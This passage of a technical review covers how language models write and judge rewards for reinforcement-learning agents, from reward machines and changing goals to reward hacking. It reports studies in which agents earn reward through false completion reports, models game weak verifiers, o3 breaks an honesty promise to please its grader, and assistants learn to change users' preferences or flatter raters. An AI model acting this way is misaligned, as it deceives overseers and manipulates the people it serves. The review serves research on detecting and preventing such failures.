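| KeyCorridor | It gave too few rewards along the way | Suggested rewards for entering new rooms or crossing doors |
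| Robot-arm tasks | The agent could settle for grasping the object without moving it | Changed the sizes of the rewards |

The missing event causes a kind of error that ordinary reward code may not have. If the agent drops the key and the machine stays in "has key", the agent gets instructions for the wrong stage from then on. Adding a transition back to "no key" fixes this, as long as it also subtracts the 0.1 reward for picking up the key.

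Creus Castanyer and colleagues state two conditions under which their machines should leave the task's best policy unchanged. No loop may earn a positive total reward, and the final reward must exceed anything the agent can collect without finishing. These conditions are enough in simple cases but not when success depends on chance. The following counterexample, which isn't in their paper, uses the rewards from the machine above and ignores discounting.

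Suppose the agent has two routes. On the first, it fails before reaching the key half the time and otherwise always succeeds. On the second, it always gets the key and opens the door, but reaches the goal only 45% of the time. The milestones earn 0.2 in total and the goal earns 1, so the average reward is 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.60 for the first route and 0.2 + 0.45 = 0.65 for the second. The machine rewards the second route more, even though the first succeeds more often. Potential-based shaping avoids this by subtracting the milestone rewards from failed episodes.

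Creus Castanyer and colleagues had open language models write reward machines for 1,000 grid tasks and used a language model to judge the results. Larger models were correct much more often than smaller ones. Mistral-Small was better at designing the machine than at writing the code to detect events.

### Recognising the events

Code that detects events usually needs access to the simulator's internal data, which a robot in a real kitchen doesn't have. *RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026) replaces the code with a vision-language model that detects from images whether, for example, a drawer is open. The same model, Gemma-4-31B, also writes the reward machines.

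Writing the machines was the easier part. In ten attempts at each of 12 tasks, the model wrote a machine equivalent to the expert's 114 times out of 120, and the other six were malformed. When Parac and Ardon supplied the list of events, all 120 were correct.

They then trained agents on existing recordings and compared the machine with two alternatives, asking Gemma whether the whole task was complete and asking it to estimate progress on the whole task. The table shows how often the trained agents succeeded.

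| Task | Judge of completion | Progress estimate | Reward machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit a red, then a green, then a blue triangle | 14% | 31% | 100% |
| Pick up a ball, then a box, then another ball | 44% | 38% | 93% |
| Open a drawer and a window | 73% | 63% | 98% |
| Put a cube in a drawer | 2% | 6% | 87% |
| Close a drawer and a window, then lock both | 9% | 10% | 53% |

The machine did best on all 12 tasks. But the agents trained with machines written by experts rather than by Gemma, so part of the advantage comes from human knowledge. The experiment doesn't test the full path from a sentence to a trained agent, although the 114 correct machines suggest that this path would often work.

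In a separate test, Parac and Ardon measured how much memory helps. Gemma estimated progress from shuffled images of a successful run, and they scored how well its estimates matched the true order, with 1 as a perfect match. For "reach a triangle, then a circle", the score was 0.54, because an image doesn't show whether the agent has already visited the triangle. Colouring visited objects yellow raised the score to 0.88. Splitting the run at the point where the agent reached the triangle, as a reward machine does, raised it to 0.99. For "reach a red object or a triangle", which needs no memory, splitting the question into two made almost no difference.

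A state machine also stores mistakes. If the vision-language model mistakes a closed drawer for an open one, the machine moves to its next state and may never return. Even at an error rate of 2% per step, the chance of at least one error about a given event in 100 steps is 87% if errors are independent.

Parac and Ardon keep a probability for each machine state instead of committing to one. They update these probabilities using rules such as "a locked drawer can't open" and the model's error rates, which they need some correctly labelled recordings to estimate. This raised success from 59% to 98% on the task of opening a drawer and a window, and from 16% to 53% on the task of closing and locking them. Agents with perfect event labels reached 97% on the second task. Gemma was worst at recognising when the drawer and window were closed.

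A finite machine can't count without limit, so it can't check whether Alice has made exactly as many concessions as Bob if the negotiation can run to any length. The events must also be recognisable when they happen. A program can detect a repeated proposal with certainty, but a machine for "polite" would need a language model to judge each remark, and one wrong judgement could leave the machine in the wrong state for the rest of the negotiation.

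## Goals that change over time or under the agent's influence

A reward machine can follow a goal through several stages, but only if somebody has written the stages down in advance. People also change their minds. Alice's user might begin by wanting any deal at all, then decide halfway through training that a poor deal is worse than none. Every way of getting rewards from a language model keeps the old goal somewhere:

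| Source of the reward | Where the old goal remains | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Judge of whole episodes | The prompt | The prompt |
| Reward model | Past labels and the network trained on them | Both |
| Reward code | The program and the task measure used to select it | Both, followed by a new search |
| Reward machine | The events and the rewards for them | The machine, and perhaps the code that detects events |

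The prompt is the easiest to change, because the language model's next judgment follows the new wording. A reward model trained on past labels takes longer to change, because the old labels still count. Suppose a language model has labeled a poor deal as better than no deal ten times. A reward model trained on old and new labels together will score the two equally after ten labels the other way, and will score no deal higher only from the eleventh. In a system like ONI, which keeps adding labels during training, the later the goal changes, the more new labels are needed to outweigh the old ones.

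When the reward is written as code, changing the prompt isn't enough to change the goal. If Eureka's task measure still counts deals, the search will keep selecting reward functions that produce deals.

### Old rewards in the learner's memory

Changing the reward doesn't change what the agent has already learned. Suppose accepting a poor offer used to earn Alice +1 and now earns −1. Bob never improves his offers, so holding firm earns 0. If Alice learns using a table of values with a learning rate of 0.1, her value for accepting starts at +1 and moves a tenth of the remaining way towards −1 each time she accepts. After seven acceptances the value is below 0, and she starts to hold firm.

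The opposite change can take much longer. If Alice has learned to refuse poor offers and her user now wants any deal, she has to accept seven poor offers by chance before accepting looks better than refusing. If she accepts one in 1,000, that takes about 7,000 offers.

Many learners also keep a replay buffer, a store of past steps and their rewards from which they draw random samples for training. Once the buffer is full, each new step pushes out the oldest one. With room for a million steps, the last old reward leaves exactly a million steps after the revision. Until then, if a share p of the stored acceptances carries the old reward, the learner's estimate for accepting settles near

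p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

| Steps since the revision | Share of old rewards | Estimated value of accepting a poor offer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | +1 |
| 250,000 | 75% | +0.5 |
| 500,000 | 50% | 0 |
| 750,000 | 25% | −0.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0% | −1 |

Alice therefore keeps accepting poor offers for about 500,000 steps, or 5,000 episodes of 100 steps. A milder revision takes longer to have any effect. If the new reward for accepting is −0.25, the estimate stays above 0 until the share of old rewards falls to 20%, after 800,000 steps. A fast simulator runs a million steps quickly, but a real robot that acts ten times a second needs 28 hours.

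Emptying the buffer removes the old rewards, but it also discards the agent's record of how the world responds to its actions, which is still accurate. It is usually better to keep the steps and recompute their rewards. Reward code can do this with little computation. A language model judge is slower and more expensive, and it needs whole episodes, which a buffer of single steps may not preserve. *The End of Reward Engineering* (Su, Sun and Yu, 2026) estimates that a GPT-4 call costs 1 to 10 cents and takes 1 to 10 seconds. At those rates, judging 10,000 stored episodes again costs $100 to $1,000 and takes 3 to 28 hours if the calls run one after another. Judging a million single steps costs a hundred times as much.

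PPO trains only on fresh episodes, so it has no old rewards stored when the goal changes. But its policy and value network are still fitted to the old goal.

### Which guarantees survive

Bahrpeyma examines what happens to the proofs about reward shaping when the reward changes during training. The answer depends on what changes:

| What changes | Do the task's best policies stay best? |
|---|---|
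| A potential, using the version current when the agent leaves a state and the version current when it arrives in the next | Yes, if the potential at the end of an episode is fixed |
| The weight on a shaping reward | Only if the weight is part of the potential |
| A bonus of some other form, such as one for novelty | Not in general |
| The whole reward, such as rewritten code or a retrained reward model | No general guarantee, unless a separate proof links the new reward to the task |

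The second row is easy to get wrong. Designers often want strong hints early in training and weak ones later. Suppose holding the key has a potential of 1, and the weight drops from 1 to 0.5 while the agent is holding it. If the program multiplies the shaping reward by the current weight, the agent gains 1 for picking the key up and loses only 0.5 for putting it down. If the weight is part of the potential, the agent also loses 0.5 when the weight drops, so the total is 0 before discounting.

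Even in the first row, the theory covers only changes to the hints and assumes that the task's own reward stays the same. If the user starts to want something else, that reward has changed, and preserving the old best policy would be a mistake.

Few methods that adapt an added reward to results are proven to keep the best policies. Among 21 methods that revise an added reward, Bahrpeyma found none that both chooses the reward by its measured effect on performance and has such a proof. The review doesn't prove that the combination is impossible. Claimed guarantees can also fail. In 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues published a way to turn arbitrary advice into a changing potential, with a proof that it kept the best policies. Behboudian and colleagues later showed that it could change the best policy, and that correcting it removed much of the benefit.

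People's feedback can change even when their goal doesn't. The review cites work by MacGlashan and colleagues, who found that human trainers tend to reward improvement on the learner's current level. A trainer may praise an action early on but not later, so stored praise can go out of date.

Successor features, a technique outside reward shaping, let an agent adapt to some changes of goal without further training. They record how much of each relevant quantity a policy will produce, separately from how much anyone values it. Suppose one of Alice's policies averages 6 points in 10 turns and another averages 4 points in 3 turns. With a penalty of 0.1 points per turn, they score 5 and 3.7. If the user becomes impatient and the penalty rises to 0.5, they score 1 and 2.5, so Alice can switch to the second policy at once. This works only for quantities that somebody thought to record, and it starts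 from behaviour the agent has already learned.

### Developing the reward and the policy together

Eureka avoids old value estimates by training a new agent for every reward function, which is expensive. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Language-instructed Skill Acquisition via Reward-Policy Co-Evolution*, present ROSKA, which carries part of the old agent over. When GPT-4o writes a new reward function, ROSKA mixes the weights of the best network so far with random ones:

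new weights = α × old weights + (1 − α) × random weights

With α at 1 the agent keeps everything it has learned, and with α at 0 it starts from scratch. For each reward function, ROSKA briefly tries 12 mixtures, using earlier results to choose the next α, and continues with the most promising one. GPT-4o wrote five rounds of six reward functions for each of six simulated robot tasks. The table shows scores on the task measure, with standard deviations, for three of these tasks.

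| Share of the old network kept | Ant | Humanoid | Robot hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.25 ± 1.31 | 7.24 ± 0.64 | 9.56 ± 2.17 |
| Half | 11.00 ± 0.71 | 8.13 ± 1.47 | 15.90 ± 2.25 |
| All | 11.06 ± 1.13 | 6.24 ± 3.76 | 21.58 ± 5.10 |
| Chosen by search | 12.07 ± 0.60 | 9.10 ± 1.06 | 24.34 ± 2.84 |

For the robot hand, keeping the whole network more than doubled the score. For the humanoid, it lowered the average score below that of agents that started from scratch, and the results varied far more. Huang and colleagues say keeping the whole network can hurt because the new reward may be too different from the old one, and because a network that has finished learning one task may have lost some of its ability to learn another.

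Across the six tasks, ROSKA's normalised score was on average 95.3% higher than Eureka's, with 89% as much training data. But the final ROSKA agent can build on up to five rounds of training, while each Eureka agent gets only one. Some of the gain may therefore come from training a single agent for longer. Training an agent for as long with one unchanged reward function would help show how much.

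GPT-4o revised the hints in these experiments, but the measure of task success stayed the same in every round. If the user reversed the goal, the best mixture would probably contain less of the old network, but no experiment tested this.

### New priorities in a health programme

ARMMAN, a non-profit in India, sends automated voice messages with health advice to pregnant women and new mothers. Health workers also phone some of them to keep them listening, but there are far more mothers than workers. ARMMAN chooses whom to call using a restless multi-armed bandit, a model for sharing out a limited resource among many people whose situations change whether or not they receive it. According to *Decisions and Deployment* (2026), the system has been in use since April 2022 and has benefited more than 350,000 mothers.

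The usual reward treats all mothers alike, giving 1 for each mother who is listening and 0 for each who isn't. But priorities change, for example when the programme moves to a new region. *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks* (Behari, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that lets a planner state a new priority in a sentence. Gemini Pro writes reward functions for that priority, and the system trains a policy on each one in simulation. Gemini then receives data on how listening is distributed by age, income, education and so on, picks the function that best fits the request, and uses it as a starting point for the next attempt.

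Behari and colleagues wrote 16 requests, each with a hidden formula for its intended meaning, and simulated the results with data from 7,668 mothers. On their scale, calling mothers at random scores 0 and training on the hidden formula scores 1.

| Reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| The old goal, all mothers alike | 0.57 |
| Gemini's first attempt | 0.87 |
| After looking at simulated results | 0.93 |

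Most of the improvement came from telling Gemini about the new priority. Having it revise its first reward function also helped on average, but not always in the expected way. For a request to favour the oldest mothers, the hidden formula valued a listening mother in that group 21 times as highly as any other. In the example that Behari and colleagues print, Gemini's first function set this ratio at about 1.7, and the revised one lowered it to 1.2.

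Vague requests also caused problems, because Gemini had to guess whom the planner meant. One request was to help the "technically challenged", by which the researchers meant women who shared a husband's or family's phone. Gemini's first example included women who couldn't read and women who preferred evening calls. Simulated results can't correct such a guess, because they show who benefits from it but don't show whom the planner meant.

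The system trains a new policy for every candidate reward function, so old rewards don't carry over when priorities change. This is practical because the simulation is small. The experiment therefore tested 16 separate goals, each from a fresh start, and never tested a change of goal during training. It also ran entirely in simulation, unlike the deployed system.

A request with two priorities, such as favouring both older mothers and mothers with low incomes, is harder because a call to one group may leave one fewer for the other. Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Act*, found that Gemini often chose reward functions that strongly favoured one group, or that were worse for both groups than another function it had already written. In their method, Gemini still writes the functions, but a simulator scores each one separately for each priority, and a rule chosen by the user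 combines the scores to select one.

Suppose one function raises listening by 20% in the first group and 1% in the second, and another raises it by 9% in both. Adding the gains favors the first function, 21 to 18. Comparing the gains of the worse-off group favors the second, as does multiplying the gains. The user still has to decide which function to use, but can at least see the trade-off.

New priorities can also harm groups that nobody mentioned. Favouring low incomes, for instance, may take calls away from educated mothers. Verma and colleagues tested whether a request to avoid such shifts would help:

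| Who chooses the function | Request to avoid side effects | Gain for the priority groups | Shift among other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | no | 6.8% | 0.302 |
| Gemini | yes | −0.3% | 0.276 |
| The rule | no | 13.1% | 0.316 |
| The rule | yes | 15.4% | 0.099 |

When Gemini made the choice, the extra request eliminated the benefit and barely reduced the side effects. With the rule, the request reduced the side effects by about two-thirds. The gain for the priority groups also rose slightly, although an extra condition would normally reduce that gain. The increase is small enough to be noise.

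Both experiments used an early version of Gemini Pro, and a current model would probably choose better. The planner would still need to specify how much they are willing to take from one group to help another. The later paper *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) fine-tunes a language model to translate stated priorities into rewards, because prompting a model to review its own reward functions works less well with weak models.

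### Adjusting objectives on the fly

Su and colleagues claim that language models can adjust objectives "on-the-fly" in response to feedback. Their main example, CARD, revises faulty code while the goal stays the same, so it doesn't show that a language model can follow a changing goal.

The researchers have proposed but not run an experiment on goals that change during training. Several agents would train for speed. After 300,000 steps, the target would change to 30% speed and 70% safety, and the language model would be told that safety now matters most. The researchers would compare revising the reward every 50,000 steps, revising it after performance drops, and changing it manually, either at once or after a day's delay. They would count how many episodes each approach needs to recover.

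Old rewards in the replay buffer might cause problems when the goal changes. If the buffer holds a million steps and the goal changes after 300,000, all the old steps would remain until the buffer was full, so after another 700,000 steps, 30% of the stored rewards would still favour speed alone. If the reward were revised every 50,000 steps, the buffer would eventually contain rewards from 20 versions, unless the program recomputed them. Su and colleagues acknowledge that frequent changes may destabilise learning and suggest scheduling them carefully.

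Another option is to stop learning before the goal starts to change. Nair and Karim (2026), in *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive NPC Behavior in Multi-Agent Combat Games*, trained five computer-controlled fighters with a shared policy that takes one of four tactics as an input. Each training episode used one tactic and a matching shaping reward. During play, a small language model, Mistral 7B, read the state of the battle every five seconds and picked the tactic. The reward and the policy stayed fixed during play, so changing the tactic could not destabilise learning.

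In 600 episodes, half of them without the language model, the model's effect depended on the opponent. It raised the squad's win rate from 11% to 24% against an opponent that switched tactics, but made the squad worse against an aggressive one. The model chose to surround the opponent in 83.8% of its 2,430 decisions, whatever the opponent was doing. Much of the improvement may therefore have come simply from surrounding, which works well against some opponents. Comparing the results with those of a squad that always surrounded would help test this. A larger model might adapt more, but this design can only switch between goals that the agent practised in training, so a user who wants a fifth tactic has to train the agent again.

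### When the agent changes what the person wants

People sometimes change their goals for their own reasons, but an agent that talks to them or chooses what they see can also change those goals. Carroll and colleagues model this with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. It adds a second kind of state, θ, which covers everything that affects how the person evaluates things, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, and the agent's actions can change θ as well as the outside world.

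Adding the missing information to the state fixed the problem of stubbornness, and a designer can do the same with θ, the person's preferences, and reward each step according to what the person thinks at that step. This gives an ordinary Markov reward, but it doesn't settle which of the person's changing preferences should count. The designer could instead have used the person's opinion at the start or at the end, and the reward would be just as well-defined.

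In their main example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob at first rates being shown them at −100. Once he has seen them he becomes a believer and rates them at +100, and he returns to his old views if the assistant stops. Counting inaction as 0, ten steps give:

| Whose opinion counts | Show conspiracies every time | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each step | −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 | 0 |
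| Bob's at the start | 10 × (−100) = −1,000 | 0 |
| Bob's at the end | 10 × 100 = 1,000 | 0 |

An assistant that maximises the total of Bob's ratings, given once per step, will change his preferences if one bad rating now leads to nine good ones later. The designer assumed that Bob's preferences were fixed and never asked the assistant to change them, but it learned to do so in training because that raised the total most. Over two steps the gain and the loss cancel out, and over three or more, changing Bob's preferences raises the total. With discounting and no time limit, it does so for any discount factor γ above 0.5.

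Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks come closest to the first row, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Training a reward model once and then optimising it can resemble the second row. Chatbot training resembles the third when people rate an answer after reading it, because flattering or misleading the rater can raise the rating.

The second row protects Bob here only because the reward model learned his preferences while he still held his old views. If he had already been a believer, the assistant would keep him one and pull him back if he began to doubt. Retraining the reward model later may not help, because Bob would then ask for more of the same.

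An assistant that relies on a person's first opinion can also change that person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. If he becomes one, he will hate it and rate every step at −10. An assistant that serves his original ambition will persuade him to become a poet and to remain one.

### Whose preferences should count?

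Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a weakness in each:

| Objective | What the agent maximises | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's opinion at each step | Rewards changing people so that they are easier to please |
| Final | Their opinion at the end, applied to every step | Ignores objections they had before the agent changed them |
| Initial | Their opinion at the start | Can lock in old views, or push someone into a life they will hate |
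| Natural shifts | The opinions they would have had without the agent | Gives no credit for helping them improve on those, and fails Derek |
| Constrained real-time | Their opinion at each step, but the agent may not alter how their preferences develop | Often leaves nothing to do |
| Myopic | The next reward only | Favours clickbait, and makes the agent less capable |
| Privileged | One set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it, and the agent may still push the person away from it |
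| ParetoUD | An improvement on inaction by the standards of every version of the person | Often leaves nothing to do |

A horizon shorter than three steps removes the agent's incentive to influence Bob, because doing so increases reward only from the third step. It also rules out any plan that takes longer to carry out. However, clickbait brings immediate reward and reduces trust later, so an agent that looks only one step ahead will choose it, while one that looks further may not. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

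The paper's own proposal, ParetoUD, is the most cautious. Bob's old self objects to any conspiracy theories, so the assistant must do nothing. This seems right for Bob, but a tutor or therapist who needed approval from every possible version of a client before acting would often be useless.

The numbers in the table don't show whether the believer's opinion should count, given that the assistant produced it. The same table would describe a good teacher if the conspiracy theories were replaced with piano practice, which a child hates at first and later loves. Carroll and colleagues make the same point with their own stories. Telling the two cases apart requires a judgement about which kinds of influence are legitimate, and a reward function contains that judgement only if someone puts it there.

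Carroll and colleagues' examples are deliberately tiny, with known preferences and a known effect for every action. They show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail with real people. Several of the objectives also require a clear idea of what "doing nothing" means, which may not be an option for a news feed that has to show something. Carroll and colleagues point out that people manage, without a complete theory, to help friends whose preferences change, and they hope that AI systems can learn similarly acceptable compromises.

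Changes in preferences matter when a language model judges a conversation, but not when it judges a robot hand spinning a pen, because no one's preferences depend on the pen. If the judge reads the finished transcript and decides whether the user was satisfied, it applies the user's final preferences, so the agent can be rewarded for changing what satisfies them. If the prompt instead asks whether the agent did what the user requested at the beginning, the judge applies the user's initial preferences, and the agent gets no credit for following a sensible change of mind.

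Asking people to explain their objective more carefully can also influence them. Blair and colleagues' system did this with ideas of respect, but it earned no reward for changing anyone's mind. If designers trained it to reach high agreement with its users, it could succeed by persuading them to adopt definitions that are easy to predict.

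## How agents exploit errors in a language model's reward, and how the reward can be checked

An agent can also earn undeserved reward without influencing anyone's preferences, by finding behaviour that the judge wrongly approves. Even a judge with high accuracy on a test set can be a poor source of reward. An untrained agent fails at almost everything, so even a low rate of wrong approvals can mean that most of the rewarded attempts are failures.

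Suppose 1% of an agent's early episodes succeed, and the judge gets 5% of the successes and 5% of the failures wrong. In 10,000 episodes, it gives these verdicts:

| | Episodes | Judge answers "yes" | Judge answers "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Failures | 9,900 | 495 | 9,405 |

The judge classifies 95% of successes and 95% of failures correctly. If 1% of 10,000 episodes succeed, it rewards 590 episodes, of which 95, or about 16%, are real successes. On a test set with equal numbers of successes and failures, 95% of the episodes it approved would be real successes. For 90% of its rewards to go to real successes when 1% of episodes succeed, it could approve only about one failure in 900.

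The harm depends on whether the errors follow a pattern. If they are random, a policy that succeeds in a share p of its episodes earns on average

0.95p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.05 + 0.9p

More success still brings more reward, so the ranking of policies stays the same and the agent only needs more episodes to learn. But suppose all 495 wrongly approved failures end with a confident report that the task is done, and the judge always accepts such a report. The report then earns a reward of 1 every time, while a real success earns 0.95 on average. The agent has also produced the report by chance about five times as often as it has really succeeded.

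A crude learner shows what happens next. In each round it repeats its past behaviours in proportion to the reward they earned:

| Round | Real successes | False reports | Average reward | Judge's accuracy on these episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 5% | 0.06 | 95% |
| 1 | 16% | 84% | 0.99 | 15% |
| 10 | 11% | 89% | 0.99 | 10% |
| 50 | 2% | 98% | 1.00 | 1% |

Real learners change more gradually, but the incentive is the same. Success improves at first and then declines, while the reward keeps rising. The judge stays the same, but its accuracy falls because the agent now produces mostly the kind of episode that the judge gets wrong.

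A reward model with a low error on its data can still lead to a policy with high regret, meaning one that falls far short of the best policy. Fluri, Lang and Abate (2024) call this an error-regret mismatch in *The Perils Of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. It happens mainly because training shifts the agent's behaviour away from that data. A low enough test error does guarantee low regret, but the error of a judge that is right 95% of the time may be far above that level.

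### What a proxy needs to be safe

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when an agent could optimize a proxy reward without risking a lower true return. They call the two rewards hackable if one policy has a higher proxy return than another but a lower true return. If no such pair of policies exists, raising the proxy return can never lower the true return.

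In their example, a robot cleans some of the rooms in a house, and its owner cares equally about the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen.

| Rooms cleaned | Owner's reward | Proxy that counts only the attic | Proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| All three | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The attic-only proxy is hackable because it gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms. The proxy that leaves out only the kitchen is safe if the robot either always or never cleans a given room, but it is hackable if the robot can act at random. For example, always cleaning only the attic earns 1 under both the proxy and the owner's reward. Cleaning the attic 90% of the time and the kitchen every time earns only 0.9 under the proxy but 1.9 under the owner's reward.

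Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent can use any stochastic policy, a proxy reward is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats all policies as equally good.

The argument is short for policies that can toss a coin at the start and remember the result. Suppose the proxy and the true reward agree on the best policy and the worst one, and rescale both so that these score 100 and 0. Suppose another policy scores 60 by the proxy and 40 by the true reward. An agent that tosses a fair coin to choose between the best and worst policies scores 50 on average by both. The proxy therefore ranks the other policy above the coin toss, while the true reward ranks it below. To rule out such conflicts, every policy must have the same score on both scales.

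Considering only policies that score well by the proxy doesn't help. Some safe and useful proxy exists for any finite set of policies, but a neural network's policies don't form a finite set in theory, because the network can adjust its probabilities continuously.

The definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A single conflicting pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if the difference is tiny or training would never get near either policy. The theorem therefore means that no accuracy short of perfect makes a reward safe to pursue without limit, but it doesn't imply that every imperfect judge will ruin an agent. Skalse and colleagues suggest treating learned rewards as aids to learning rather than as specifications of what people want.

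### Rewards that suit one learner

People make related mistakes when they design rewards by hand. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) examines the common practice of replacing a sparse reward with one that is easier to learn from, then adjusting it by trial and error.

Booth and colleagues confirmed in computational experiments that a reward can overfit to the learning algorithm and its settings, so that it works well with the learner its designer used but not with others. They found the same overfitting when they watched experts design rewards in a controlled study that imitated the experts' usual working conditions.

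The experts also tended to ask how good each action was in each state, compared with the alternatives. But the agent maximises the sum of the rewards, and sensible values for single actions can still give the wrong behaviour a higher total. The reward flooding in Claude's code is a similar mistake.

Eureka automates trial and error with a single learning algorithm, so it clearly risks the same overfitting. A simple test is to train a second agent with a different algorithm or different settings before trusting the winning reward function.

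### Shortcuts past judges, rubrics and verifiers

Most of the recent evidence comes from training language models themselves. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program called a verifier checks each response, for example by comparing the final answer with the correct one or running tests on code. In other training, a language model judges the response as a whole or against a list of criteria called a rubric.

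A survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, traces failures in all these methods to compression. People care about truth, tone, safety and much else, but the score is a single number, so very different responses can earn the same score. A valid proof and an invented one may look alike to an evaluator. If the invented one is easier to produce, training will favour it. The survey divides the shortcuts by what the model exploits:

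| What the model exploits | Examples |
|---|---|
| Surface features that often accompany good answers | Length, flattery, formatting |
| Steps that the evaluator doesn't check | A lucky guess with invented reasoning |
| Weaknesses of the reward model, judge or rubric | Hidden errors, selective compliance |
| The system that runs the tests | Altered tests or logs |

The problem remains when a language model replaces human raters. Wang, Tian and colleagues point out that the agent then learns from one model's approximation of what people value, including its blind spots. Verifiers rely less on subjective judgement, but they often check very little.

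*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) tested how models exploit such a narrow check. Each puzzle describes some trains and labels each one eastbound or westbound. The model must give a general rule for the direction, such as "trains with a red car go east". A weak verifier only checks whether the answer gives every train in the puzzle the right direction, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains one by one without finding a rule.

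To detect this, Helff and colleagues rename all the trains and cars and check the same answer again. A real rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of names doesn't. They count an answer as a shortcut if it passes the original check but fails after the renaming.

Models trained with RLVR, including the GPT-5 family and Olmo 3, used shortcuts, while the GPT-4 family and Ministral used none. Together, the models used 40 shortcuts on the ten easiest difficulty levels and 458 on the ten hardest. GPT-5-mini used none at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 84 at high.

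These families differ in many ways besides RLVR, so the comparison alone doesn't identify the cause. A training experiment by Helff and colleagues provides stronger evidence. They trained two identical models, changing only the verifier. The model trained on the weak check began to exploit it partway through training, and the gap between its scores on the two checks kept growing. For the model trained on the renaming check, the gap stayed near zero. All the results come from one type of logic puzzle, so they don't show how common such shortcuts are elsewhere.

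A reward can also spread behaviour that it never scores. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, to reinforcement learning. For the crude learner above, it takes the form

change in a trait's share = covariance of the trait with reward ÷ average reward

The covariance is positive if episodes with the trait tend to earn more, whatever the reason. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, a simple simulated policy earned reward only for the quality of its actions. Traits that tended to accompany high quality still became more common, and those that tended to accompany low quality became rarer. A trait that never appeared in any action could not spread. So if better answers tend to be longer, training may produce longer answers even if length doesn't affect the judge's score.

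### Learning to please the grader

In these examples, the agent doesn't need to know that a judge exists. The learner in the first table repeats what earned reward. An agent that is a language model has been trained on text about graders and reward, so it could learn a more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking.

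Reward-seeking is hard to detect during training because a model that follows the developers and one that follows the grader behave identically when the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, the researchers changed what models believed about the grader by training two copies of the same model on invented documents with opposite claims. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, these preferences are reversed.

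The tests used versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could finish its task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Documents say the grader rewards task completion | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
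|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version sided with the grader under both sets of documents. Both sets made the early version break promises much less often than it originally did, perhaps because any text about honesty made the model more honest. The differences between columns are therefore more informative than the individual rates.

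The trend also appeared in neutral choices of coding style. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions of the model increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences, such as using double quotes, over those of users or developers, though the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. The model's choices changed much less over training when the conflict in the documents was between two authorities other than the grader.

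Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests. Its behaviour moved towards the grader's preferences by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original model. Learning specific cheats may therefore make a model more sensitive to graders in general.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, which has published versions from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. This was a course project on one family of models, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it suggests that RLVR doesn't always have this effect. Olmo 3 also used shortcuts in the train puzzles. If both results hold, a model can exploit a verifier even when its beliefs about what the grader wants have little influence on its behavior.

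The variety of training tasks may be one reason for the difference. The blog post *Physics of RL* proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, because the same strategy can work in many environments.

Suppose a developer can run 10,000 episodes. Spread over ten environments, that gives the model 1,000 episodes to learn the habits that work in each, but spread over 1,000 environments, it gives only ten in each, too few to learn much that is specific to one of them. Either way, the model can use all 10,000 episodes to practice working out what the grader probably checks.

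*Physics of RL* explores the idea in a simple mathematical model. As the number of environments grows, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at the start. This requires that thinking about the reward works better than direct skill at first and carries over to new environments at least as well. The post describes some of the model's assumptions as unrealistic and proposes experiments to test them. A reader commented that arithmetic also carries over between tasks and is not reward-seeking. Variety should therefore favour useful general skills too, and how much it favours each is an empirical question. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) has since presented a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help to answer that question.

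Reward-seeking in this sense matters mainly when the agent is a language model. The simulated hand that learned to spin a pen from Eureka's reward code has no concept of a grader, but it can still exploit any error in that code.

### Does scoring each step help?

Scoring each step makes credit assignment easier, but it also gives the agent more chances to exploit scoring errors. Suppose a judge approves 95% of useful steps and 5% of useless ones, and each approval earns 1. An agent that solves the task in 10 useful steps earns 9.5 on average, while one that takes 200 useless steps earns 10. With the same error rates but only one verdict per episode, the first agent would earn 0.95 on average and the second 0.05.

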